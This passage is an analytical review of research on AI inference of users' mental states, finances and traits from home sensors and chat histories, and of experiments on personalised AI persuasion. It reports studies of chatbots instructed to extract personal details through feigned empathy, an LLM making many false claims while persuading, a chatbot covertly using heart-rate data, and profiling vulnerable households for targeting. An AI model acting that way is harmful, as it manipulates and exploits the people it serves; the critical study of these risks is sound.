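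Personal models do not always work either. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) used phone and smartwatch data to predict which social-media sessions people would regret. It reports AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Personal models reached 0.70 for only five of 19 people. Adding smartwatch data raised one person's score above that threshold and lowered another's below it, so the total stayed at five. Results are better for some conditions. *PocketPPD* (2026), which covers depression after childbirth, cites personalised models that reached 0.85 using heart rate and activity from Fitbits. But personal models need data from each person, and if someone is already depressed when they get the device, the model may use the depressed state as its baseline.

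### OAK-Mind: inferring change without training

Ji and colleagues built a system that infers a change within one person without labelled examples from anybody else. It receives a student's answers to a first questionnaire, the sensor data from the 14 days before that questionnaire, and the sensor data from the 14 days before a second questionnaire at least 50 days later. It then classifies the student's depression or anxiety score as improved, unchanged or worsened.

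OpenAI's GPT-5.4 performs every step. Four copies of the model compare the two periods, each covering one subject, which is sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Each copy has a short summary of published research on its subject. Another copy weighs the four accounts against each other, since a student may be sleeping worse but going out more. A final copy estimates how the student would now answer the questionnaire and compares the total with the first score.

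Ji and colleagues tested the system on 124 students from GLOBEM and 40 from the College Experience Study, which followed students for four years. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "stable" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Best of five trained models | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
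| OAK-Mind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Only the first column shows a clear gain. The 0.04 lead in the second column amounts to fewer than two students. The trained models were also at a disadvantage, because they had only 290 training examples in GLOBEM and 93 in College Experience. Still, the division of labour evidently helped, since GPT-5.4 given the same data in a single prompt scored exactly the same on depression as always answering "stable".

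It is hard to tell how much of OAK-Mind's success comes from the sensors. The system also uses each student's first score, which is informative by itself because a student who starts at 0 cannot improve and one who starts at 6 cannot get worse. None of the comparisons tested the first score without the sensor data. The study counts any movement on the scale as a change, so a student who goes from 1 to 2 is classed as having worsened. It also includes only students with complete sensor data for both periods, which may exclude people who became too unwell to charge a phone or wear a wristband.

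Even a modest result matters for household assistants, because such a system is now easy to build. Developers used to need hundreds of people who would share both sensor data and questionnaire answers, but OAK-Mind needs a general language model and one set of answers from the user, which a wellness feature could collect during device setup.

### TimeSRL: predicting a score for strangers

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, tackled the harder task of estimating scores for people who were not in the model's training data. They argue that raw numbers transfer badly because their scale and meaning differ between groups and devices, and that descriptions in words transfer better. For example, "Sleep was broken on one night and then recovered" could describe either Anna or Ben.

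Their model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen with four billion parameters, first writes a summary of 14 days of data. It then predicts the questionnaire score from the summary alone. Nobody knows what the ideal summary would contain, so Fan and colleagues trained the model by trial and error. For each case it produced eight summaries with predictions, and each prediction p earned a reward that depended on its distance from the true score y:

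r = exp(−(p − y)² / (2 × 1.2²))

A perfect prediction scored 1, an error of one point scored 0.71, and an error of three points scored 0.04. Training made the model more likely to write summaries like those that had led to good predictions.

Fan and colleagues trained their model on two of GLOBEM's yearly groups and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each group was the test once. Its average error for depression was 1.22 points on the scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.26 for the best earlier method, 1.34 for linear regression, 1.68 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt, and 2.88 for the untrained Qwen model. For anxiety, its error was 1.24, compared with 1.28 for the best earlier method. In the College Experience data, it tied with the best earlier method on depression, at 1.13, and its error on anxiety was 0.01 lower.

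The trained model is consistently at or near the top, but it beats linear regression on GLOBEM by about a tenth of a point. An error of 1.2 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the scale is short. If students' scores were, hypothetically, spread evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3, a program that ignored the sensors and always answered 1 would be off by 1 point on average. Fan and colleagues do not report how well such a constant guess would do on their data.

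They also moved models between the two studies without retraining. A model trained on College Experience had an error of 1.43 for depression on GLOBEM, compared with 3.19 for the best earlier method. The earlier method, perhaps because it could use only the features that the two studies shared, did worse than always answering 3, which can never be off by more than 3 points. The new model's error is therefore more useful on its own than in the comparison. It suggests that patterns learned from one group of students carry over to another with a moderate loss of accuracy, though both groups were American college students.

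One case from the study shows how an untrained language model can misinterpret a person's behaviour. A student spent most of two weeks at home, saw few people and slept 2.3 hours on one night. GPT-5 described this as avoidance and social withdrawal and predicted an anxiety score of 4, while the untrained Qwen model predicted 6. The student's actual score was 1, as the trained model predicted. The two weeks ended on 17 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when staying at home and seeing few people was normal.

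### Sensors fixed in the home

Most of the sensor evidence on depression comes from students' phones and wristbands. Extending it to speakers, cameras and motion sensors assumes that these devices can capture the same behaviour. One difficulty is that a phone usually belongs to one person, while a motion sensor in the hallway registers whoever walks past. If the kitchen light goes on at three every morning, somebody is awake, but the data don't show whether it is the depressed father or the daughter with exams.

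Researchers have studied sensors in real homes mainly with older people, many of whom live alone, which avoids that problem. Passive infrared detectors register movement, contact switches register doors opening, and pressure pads register someone getting out of bed. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) describes how software learns a person's usual routine and looks for departures from it. Studies collected in *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* found that people with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that often precedes dementia) used the kitchen and bathroom more than others did, woke more often at night and missed more medication. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place* describes an experiment in which people with this impairment also spent longer looking into the refrigerator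 and cupboards.

These are differences between groups, and a particular person may open the refrigerator often for reasons unrelated to mood, such as hunger. Changes over time are again more promising, but there is less evidence from real homes. *Floor Plan-Agnostic Detection of Gait Speed Drifts Using Ambient Sensors* (2026) describes a way to detect that someone is walking more slowly, using only motion and door sensors and no floor plan. Its data come from simulations of four house layouts, which did not include visitors, pets or rearranged furniture.

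Of the states studied in this work, loneliness is the closest to a feeling. *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults* (Párraga Vico, Morcillo Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies. Data from motion and door sensors correlated at about 0.48 with scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores. One system with several kinds of sensor accounted for about 86%. The reviewers caution that most of the high figures come from small samples in controlled or semi-controlled settings, and that researchers have tested each model only in the study that produced it.

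Researchers also distinguish loneliness from isolation. A door sensor can measure isolation by recording how often someone goes out or has visitors. But isolation and loneliness are only modestly correlated, and a person who rarely leaves the house may be content while someone in a full house may be very lonely. *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness* describes a study in 17 homes, in which researchers told participants that the sensors would track behaviour that might go with loneliness but would not measure loneliness directly.

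Radio sensing captures the body in more detail. MIT News reported in 2017 that a laptop-sized box can detect breathing, pulse and walking speed from small changes in the frequency of reflected radio waves. In *What radio waves tell us about sleep*, He, Li and colleagues compared such a system with polysomnography, the standard overnight recording of sleep, in 880 people. The system classified 30-second stretches as waking, light sleep, deep sleep or dreaming sleep with 80.5% accuracy, and it detected sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops, with an AUC of 0.89. An MIT thesis, *Contactless Sleep and Physiological Monitoring Using Artificial Intelligence and Radio Waves*, describes a way to separate the breathing of two people who share a bed, which can help with the problem of telling household members apart.

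This is much stronger evidence than anything in the depression studies, but it concerns sleep. To infer mood from it, a company would also have to rely on the link between sleep and depression found in studies of wearables, and each step loses information. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a radio sensor's measure of sleep correlates at 0.8 with actual sleep, and actual sleep correlates at 0.3 with depression scores. If nothing else connects the sensor's measure to depression, the two will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Even if the sensor measured sleep perfectly, the correlation would be only 0.3.

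### Voice assistants and cognitive decline

Cognitive decline is a lasting vulnerability, and a smart speaker might detect it from the way people give commands. The first studies took place under controlled conditions. In *Evaluating Voice-Assistant Commands for Dementia Detection*, Liang, Batsis and colleagues (2022) found that overall performance, commands about music and phone calls, and the speech recogniser's output were the most informative. The recogniser's output could be informative because recognisers make more errors with people who have dementia.

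Speaking rate is another clue to cognitive impairment, but a weak one. *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks* (Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi, 2025) analysed the speech of 89 people aged 65 to 94 as they read commands to Alexa. Those with lower scores on a cognitive test spoke more slowly on average, but the speaking rates of people with dementia, mild impairment and no impairment overlapped widely. Because participants read the commands aloud, their choice of words could not provide a clue. In *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 35 older adults made assigned requests in their own words, though still in a controlled setting.

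The same research group also followed 35 people for a year and a half. In *Exploiting Longitudinal Speech Sessions via Voice Assistant Systems for Early Detection* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2024), Alexa asked them 18 questions every three months. Adding each person's earlier sessions raised the average F1 from 59% to 71% with features of the sound and from 62% to 75% with features of the words. But the questions included naming animals for a minute and counting backwards, so Alexa was giving a cognitive test rather than overhearing everyday requests. The 243 sessions also came from only 35 people, so if one person's sessions were in both the training and test data, recognising that person could account for some of the gain.

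*Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, collected everyday commands from 15 people at home over 18 months, about 47 a week from each. Eight of them had cognitive test scores that indicated mild impairment. The researchers tested the model for detecting impairment only on people it had not learned from, so it could not succeed by recognising the speaker. The best version was right 73.8% of the time, or for about 11 people in 15.

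Qi and colleagues tried 34 combinations of features and models, and many were close to 50% accurate. Coin tosses would classify at least 11 of the 15 people correctly about 6% of the time, so the best of 34 attempts does not establish that a smart speaker can detect cognitive decline from shopping lists and timers. The result does justify a larger study, because the data come from real homes, and companies already store such recordings.

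### Poor for diagnosis, useful for targeting

A detector can be too inaccurate for a doctor to use and still be worth money to a seller. In an example with hypothetical figures, 100 out of 1,000 people are vulnerable, say because they are depressed. The detector flags 80% of the vulnerable people (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 80% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
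|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not vulnerable | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 people flagged, only 80 (31%) are vulnerable. As with scowls and anger, most flags are wrong because people who aren't vulnerable outnumber those who are by nine to one. A doctor who took each flag as a diagnosis would be wrong about 180 people and would miss 20 who are vulnerable. A clinic could still use the flags to decide whom to interview first, as long as the interviews take place.

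A seller can skip the interviews, because a wrong flag only wastes an offer. Suppose that 5% of vulnerable people buy, compared with 1% of others. Contacting all 1,000 people, 100 of them vulnerable, brings 5 + 9 = 14 sales, a rate of 1.4%. Contacting only the 260 flagged people, 80 of them vulnerable, brings 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 sales, a rate of 2.2%. The sales rate is over 50% higher, even though most of the flagged people are not vulnerable.

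Targeting lowers total sales, so it helps the seller only when contacting people has a downside. In the home it does, because people unplug a speaker that keeps interrupting them with offers. Targeting also raises vulnerable people's share of sales, from 36% (5 of 14) when the seller contacts everyone to 69% (4 of 5.8) when the seller contacts only those flagged. This can happen without anyone planning it, just as offers can end up on evenings when a parent is exhausted.

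The result depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. Most of the models above would probably fall short of 80% sensitivity and specificity on new people. If both are 60%, the detector flags 420 people, 60 of them correctly, and the sales rate is 1.6%, barely better than contacting everyone.

The estimate of the seller's gain depends even more on the assumption that vulnerable people are five times as likely to buy, which none of these sensing studies tested. If they bought at the same rate as everyone else, even a perfect detector would gain the seller nothing.

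## Tests of what conversation and device logs reveal

A motion sensor in the kitchen can detect that somebody is up at three in the morning. If that person also asks a smart speaker how long a bank can freeze an account, a language model can guess why they are awake. Researchers have begun to test how much a model can infer from what people type or say to an assistant.

### From a week of requests to a guess about debt

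Suppose a family makes five requests in one week. The last column is an invented estimate of how many times more common each request is in households behind on their bills than in other households.

| Day | Request | Why it might suggest debt | Another explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cancel the film subscription | Cutting costs | Nobody watches it | 2 |
| Tuesday | Find a cheap dinner for four | Cutting costs | Cousins are visiting | 1.5 |
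| Wednesday | Set a reminder to ring the bank | Missed payment | Lost card | 2 |
| Thursday | Turn the heating down to 16 degrees | Cutting costs | Warm weather | 1.5 |
| Friday | Look up prices of used cellos | Selling possessions | A child wants lessons | 2 |

None of the requests mentions debt, but Bayes' rule shows how they add up:

odds after the week = odds before the week × 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 2

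If 10% of households are behind on their bills, the odds that a given household is behind start at 1 to 9. Any one request would raise the probability to 18% at most. Together, the requests multiply the odds by 18, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. A family saving for a holiday might cancel the subscription, cook cheaply and lower the heating for the same reason. If those three requests count as one clue with a ratio of 2, the probability falls to 47%. The model may also misread a single request, for example by assuming that the family is selling a cello when it wants to buy one. A visiting aunt may have asked for the bank reminder. A model that considers only debt will treat the week's requests as evidence of debt, even though other explanations fit them about as well. A parent who is ill and on reduced pay might make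 all five requests, as might one who is preparing to separate and wants to close a joint account.

Language models do not usually carry out this calculation explicitly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting a profile from a conversation. The model has to list everything personal it can infer from the user's messages, with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each inference. The lowest scores are for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". The model also has to record stable facts about the user instead of one-time statements, so a request for a cheap dinner could easily become "cooks on a tight budget". The software in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) takes up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations, with up to four messages from each, and sorts its inferences into six categories, including relationships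 and goals.

A confidence score of 0.7 should mean that seven in ten guesses with that score are right. Researchers can check this only by comparing the guesses with the truth.

ChatGPT already keeps notes about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these memory entries from 80 users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the person wanted. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, rated 77% of the entries as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the other 9%, though some of that information may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that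 the user likes Nirvana.

Most of these entries repeat what people said. But even an accurate entry can mislead later, because it may omit that a problem was temporary. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) gives examples, with identifying details changed, in which a question about a cough became a "persistent dry cough" and a household's disconnected electricity became part of a user's profile. Unless somebody corrects such an entry, it can remain after the bill is paid. Both studies cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since introduced a version that combines information from many conversations in the background.

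### Personality and demographics from real chat histories

Researchers estimated bloggers' age, gender and personality from their writing long before ChatGPT. The current line of work began in 2023, when Staab and colleagues showed that general language models could infer attributes such as location, age and income from people's Reddit comments. Earlier methods needed a classifier trained for the purpose, whereas anyone can ask a language model to make these inferences.

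Personality was harder to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared ChatGPT's estimates of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with people's self-reports. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.31 with the self-reports, which means they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in people's answers.

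For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also took a standard personality test. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three groups on each trait from their chats. Its highest accuracy was 61%, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and worst on conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved its results.

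Whether 61% is good depends on the sizes of the three groups. If they were equal, guessing would be right a third of the time, but if more than half of the people were in one group, always choosing that group would come close to 61%. Cögendez and colleagues give a more useful comparison for extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were one third, accuracy would be 48%, so the model would still be wrong slightly more often than right. A newer model might do better, but people probably reflect on their relationships less often when talking to a kitchen speaker than when typing to ChatGPT.

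*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested whether removing personal statements protects people. The researchers used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with a short survey as ground truth. Meta's Llama 3.3 first flagged messages in which people directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The researchers removed those messages and had the same model infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the inferences using F1, weighted by how common each answer is.

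| Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is less remarkable than it looks, because it is easy to guess that a person in this group who writes in Portuguese is Brazilian. Place names may also have helped. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but according to its methods section the researchers used that step only to count disclosures. For age, the language model barely beat the conventional classifier. Zaman and Garimella report that the model's prediction typically settled on the right country or gender after only the first 5% of a history, but this figure excludes everyone for whom it never did.

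Even so, the study shows that deleting what people say about themselves does not make a chat history anonymous. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and did not recognise that any of the 59 people aged 45 or over were that old. In its explanations, it took technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American and contemporary interests as a sign of being young. A household assistant making such guesses could mistake a grandmother for her grandson because she asked about 3D modelling software.

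A household assistant's provider usually already knows the customer's country from the delivery address. More personal attributes were harder to infer. Among 212 of the Indian participants, the model scored 0.78 for education, 0.56 for monthly income and 0.52 for voting preference. The same people's Google searches gave a higher score of 0.62 for income.

Users often disclose their state of mind directly, so the provider doesn't need to infer it. In the unfiltered histories, 34.5% of messages contained personal information, and about one in nine of those concerned the person's mental state, personality or mood. That is roughly 4% of all messages, or 50,000 in this collection.

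### Chatbots designed to ask

A chatbot can ask for personal information that people don't volunteer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that chatbots produced much weaker estimates of users' personalities when told to act as ordinary assistants than when told to assess personality. Long personal accounts also reveal personality. Wright and colleagues had seven commercial models score the Big Five traits from video diaries and spontaneous streams of thought. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by other people typically do.

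In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's instructions affect what people disclose. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. The neutral chatbots only conversed. The direct ones asked for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefit" ones helped with a request before asking. The "reciprocal" ones also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants did not learn the study's full purpose until afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation.

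All three kinds of probing chatbot collected significantly more details than the neutral ones. The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most, with no significant difference between them, although the paper's abstract describes the reciprocal version's social strategy as the most effective. People minded the reciprocal version less. They trusted it about as much as the neutral chatbots and were equally unlikely to report giving it false information. Of 40 participants whose false answers the researchers could confirm, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and four to a reciprocal one. A company might therefore get more details from a direct or user-benefit chatbot but more accurate ones from a reciprocal chatbot.

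More than 90% of people who talked to a probing chatbot gave some personal data, compared with 24% of those who saw a form offering a more personal experience in return for data. People mostly disclosed mundane details, such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often revealed health conditions or income. The experiment measured disclosure to a stranger's chatbot in a paid study, so it doesn't show how much a family would tell a device it has used for years. But anyone who can publish a chatbot or an add-on for a speaker could use the method, because it needs only a paragraph of instructions.

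### How well people foresee an inference

People can hold back a detail only if they realise it gives something away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short comments each and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each one. Each comment was meant to reveal one attribute. Because "likely" and "very likely" both counted as correct on a five-point scale, random answers would have identified that attribute 40% of the time. Participants identified it 48% of the time, and only 8% of them got all four right. Participants did best on location, at up to 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

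Participants also often thought that a model could infer things it could not, so people do not simply underestimate these systems. They seem not to know which details matter. When participants tried to rewrite a comment so that it no longer revealed the attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Their most common approach was to rephrase the comment but leave the clue in. One person changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model could still infer that the writer was a taxi driver.

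That example also shows a weakness of the test. Someone who drives people around may be the only one of their friends with a car. A language model wrote the comments for invented people, so "taxi driver" was correct because the invented profile said so. Many real comments like this would come from people with cars and other jobs, so the same inference would often be wrong. Household requests are usually even shorter than these comments, and people do not edit them before speaking.

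### Habits, purchases and intentions

Predicting what someone will do next is different from knowing what they intend. The simplest method for device logs counts how often one action follows another. The estimated probability that action j follows action i is

P(j after i) = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

where n_ij is the number of times j has followed i. Suppose the television came on after the dishwasher on 28 of the last 40 evenings. The method predicts the television with a probability of 0.70, and it needs no idea of why anyone watches. It works best on habits, which involve little deciding. A man who has decided to leave his wife may still run the dishwasher and switch on the television every evening until he goes. His log also contains no earlier departures from which a model could learn the pattern.

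Purchase intent has a similar ambiguity. A shop can score its predictions against what people buy, but purchases do not always reveal intentions. A model that predicts a family will reorder coffee every three weeks will often be right, even if nobody had formed an intention to buy it. A person can also intend to buy a cot and then receive one from a friend. To test an inference about intention, researchers would have to ask people about their plans before they act, then check the model against both their answers and what they later did.

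*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have the more basic ability to notice that something is wrong in a home. The researchers gave 13 models a total of 4,400 cases. Some were snapshots of 62 devices, where the heater and the air conditioner might both be on, for example. Others were sequences of events, such as a tap running for hours, with a short description of the household. The researchers took normal behaviour from real smart-home data and from scenarios written by GPT-5, then edited some of it to create the faults.

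Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, correctly judged whether a home was normal in 66.1% of the cases that a snapshot could settle and 57.8% of those that required a sequence, where a coin toss would be right half the time. Zou and colleagues also found that models that detected a fault often failed to identify its cause. This is indirect evidence about inferring intentions, since a model that cannot tell why a tap is running is unlikely to infer why someone has packed a suitcase. But newer models may do considerably better, and conversation may reveal a person's plans more clearly than a log reveals a broken humidifier.

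People tell assistants their plans. Among the users with saved memory entries in Dash and colleagues' study, 68% had at least one that recorded an intention. A language model can also help design a system that looks for intentions people haven't stated. When *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested a request for software to profile employees secretly, ChatGPT proposed using signs such as emptier calendars and less contact with other teams to estimate who was likely to resign. The test did not measure whether such a system would work, and a calendar may be emptier for another reason, such as a deadline.

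### Debt, gambling and scams

Cögendez and colleagues scored guesses about personality, and Zaman and Garimella scored guesses about demographics, income and politics. Neither study scored guesses about debt, gambling problems or susceptibility to scams, though a seller or fraudster would have more use for these facts than for a person's country or extraversion.

The closest result to a test for financial distress is the score of 0.56 for income, which is a poor substitute. A surgeon with two mortgages may be closer to missing a payment than a pensioner who owns a small flat. Direct statements about money are better evidence. In Zaman and Garimella's collection, about 6% of the messages with personal information, or some 25,000, concerned wealth or salary. These would include questions about negotiating a raise as well as complaints about unpaid rent, so a fair test would compare a model's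 guesses with missed payments or a questionnaire about money worries.

Interest in gambling is hard to distinguish from harm. Someone who asks a smart speaker for the odds on every match may bet small sums for fun or only follow the sport, while someone in serious trouble may place bets on a phone and never mention them to the speaker. The ground truth would have to record loss of control and its consequences, as clinical questionnaires on gambling do.

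Scam susceptibility may be the hardest of the three to infer from conversation. A woman who asks her assistant whether a message that claims to be from her bank is genuine is being cautious, but a model could easily classify her as confused about scams. People who believe the message have no reason to ask. A model that learned from such questions could flag careful people and miss those about to send money.

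## Experiments on whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

Knowing that a woman is outgoing, or that she is exhausted tonight, gives a seller power over her only if it helps change what she does. A household assistant can use stable traits such as extraversion, and demographic facts such as age, to decide what to say. It can also use a passing state such as exhaustion to decide when to speak. Researchers have tested persuasion based on traits and demographic facts on large numbers of people, but evidence on passing states is scarce.

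### Personality traits

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages linked to a personality trait. In a database of users' likes and personality scores, for example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and those who liked "Making People Laugh" extraverted.

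A British beauty retailer's advertising campaign reached 3.1 million women. Some saw an advertisement written for their own personality type, and others saw one written for the opposite type. The odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high with the matching advertisement. But there were only 390 purchases, so matching added about five for every 100,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. In a campaign for a crossword app, matching advertisements to people's openness raised the odds of installing it by 31%, mainly among people low in openness.

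Comparing matched with mismatched advertisements exaggerates the value of knowing the person, because an advertisement written for extraverts may put introverts off. The third campaign, for a puzzle game, instead compared a version tailored to introverts with the company's standard advertisement. The audience leaned introverted, and 0.37% of the people who saw the tailored version installed the game, compared with 0.32% for the standard one. The tailored text opened with "Phew! Hard day?", so it may have appealed to tired people as much as to introverted ones. A household assistant might be able to tell who had had a hard day, which the researchers could not. Facebook's software also influences which members of an audience see an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not control.

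*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasive messages written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT on 1,788 people. It ran 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that matched their personality, politics or moral views, and 20 gave significant results. Most of the tests compared messages written for different kinds of people.

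Their last study instead compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement based on their most unusual trait. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the personalised version 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $58 more. These effects were small, at 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant. Nobody paid for anything, and the personality scores came from a questionnaire, which is more accurate than an inference from chats.

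*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used ratings as its outcome. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, judged ten real political advertisements from Facebook. They rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its appeal to openness was close to their own level of openness. These ratings do not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

### Demographic facts and stated opinions

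In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. They assigned topics and sides at random. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

With these facts, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without them, raising the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, those odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The facts did not make human opponents more persuasive, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

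The 81% therefore combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the facts, and the odds were about 1.81 / 1.22 = 1.48 times as high with them as without. That is still a large effect, but each version took part in only 150 debates and the p-value was 0.04, so the true effect could be much smaller. On topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, even the advantage over human opponents was no longer significant, although the estimate was still 64%.

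Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions. They suspect that GPT-4 used the facts to choose its arguments. In a debate about school uniforms, for example, it might emphasise cost with one person and discipline with another.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on earlier conversations that included personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine demographic and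 political facts.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation made it about 5% more effective. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

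Many of those claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. A household assistant could therefore mislead people it knows nothing about by making many confident claims.

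### Why the results differ

Salvi and colleagues found a large effect of personalisation, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments tested manipulation, suggest that such conflicts arise partly because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently.

Differences in the comparison message probably explain much of the variation in results. Matching looks most effective when compared with an advertisement written for the opposite personality, less effective when compared with a generic advertisement, and least effective when compared with a model that already argues well. A model can also learn about people during a conversation. If a man says he opposes a new bus lane because his shop needs deliveries, the model can respond to that without having a profile of him. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues counted as unpersonalised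 were therefore already partly adapted to the person.

This may also be why giving the model more data did not help more. Salvi and colleagues provided six demographic facts. Hackenburg and colleagues provided people's own opinions and reasons, which ought to be more useful, but participants were likely to mention those reasons anyway. The debates in Salvi and colleagues' study had a fixed structure and asked people to defend a side they might not believe in, so participants may have revealed less about what they really thought.

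The studies also differ in topic, and some topics are easier to tailor than others. A copywriter can promote a trip to Rome with museums for one person and nightlife for another, but has fewer options with a pair of trainers. Matz and colleagues also suggest that people respond more to matching when a purchase is expensive, because they care more about choosing well. Each team also measured a different outcome, and ratings of an advertisement generally change more easily than purchases do.

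With 150 debates per version of GPT-4, a difference had to be large to be statistically significant, so a significant estimate is likely to be too high. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues is much more precise and is the better guide to political conversations with a capable model.

A one-sentence offer from an assistant on a kitchen speaker is closer to the ads in the advertising studies. The assistant has little time to learn about the listener, so a stored profile could help it more. In a longer conversation the profile probably adds little, but the conversation itself is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more.

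### Passing states

One experiment has tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it receives signals from a person's body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset. In each conversation, the model argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the headset also sent the model data on the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

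Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without.

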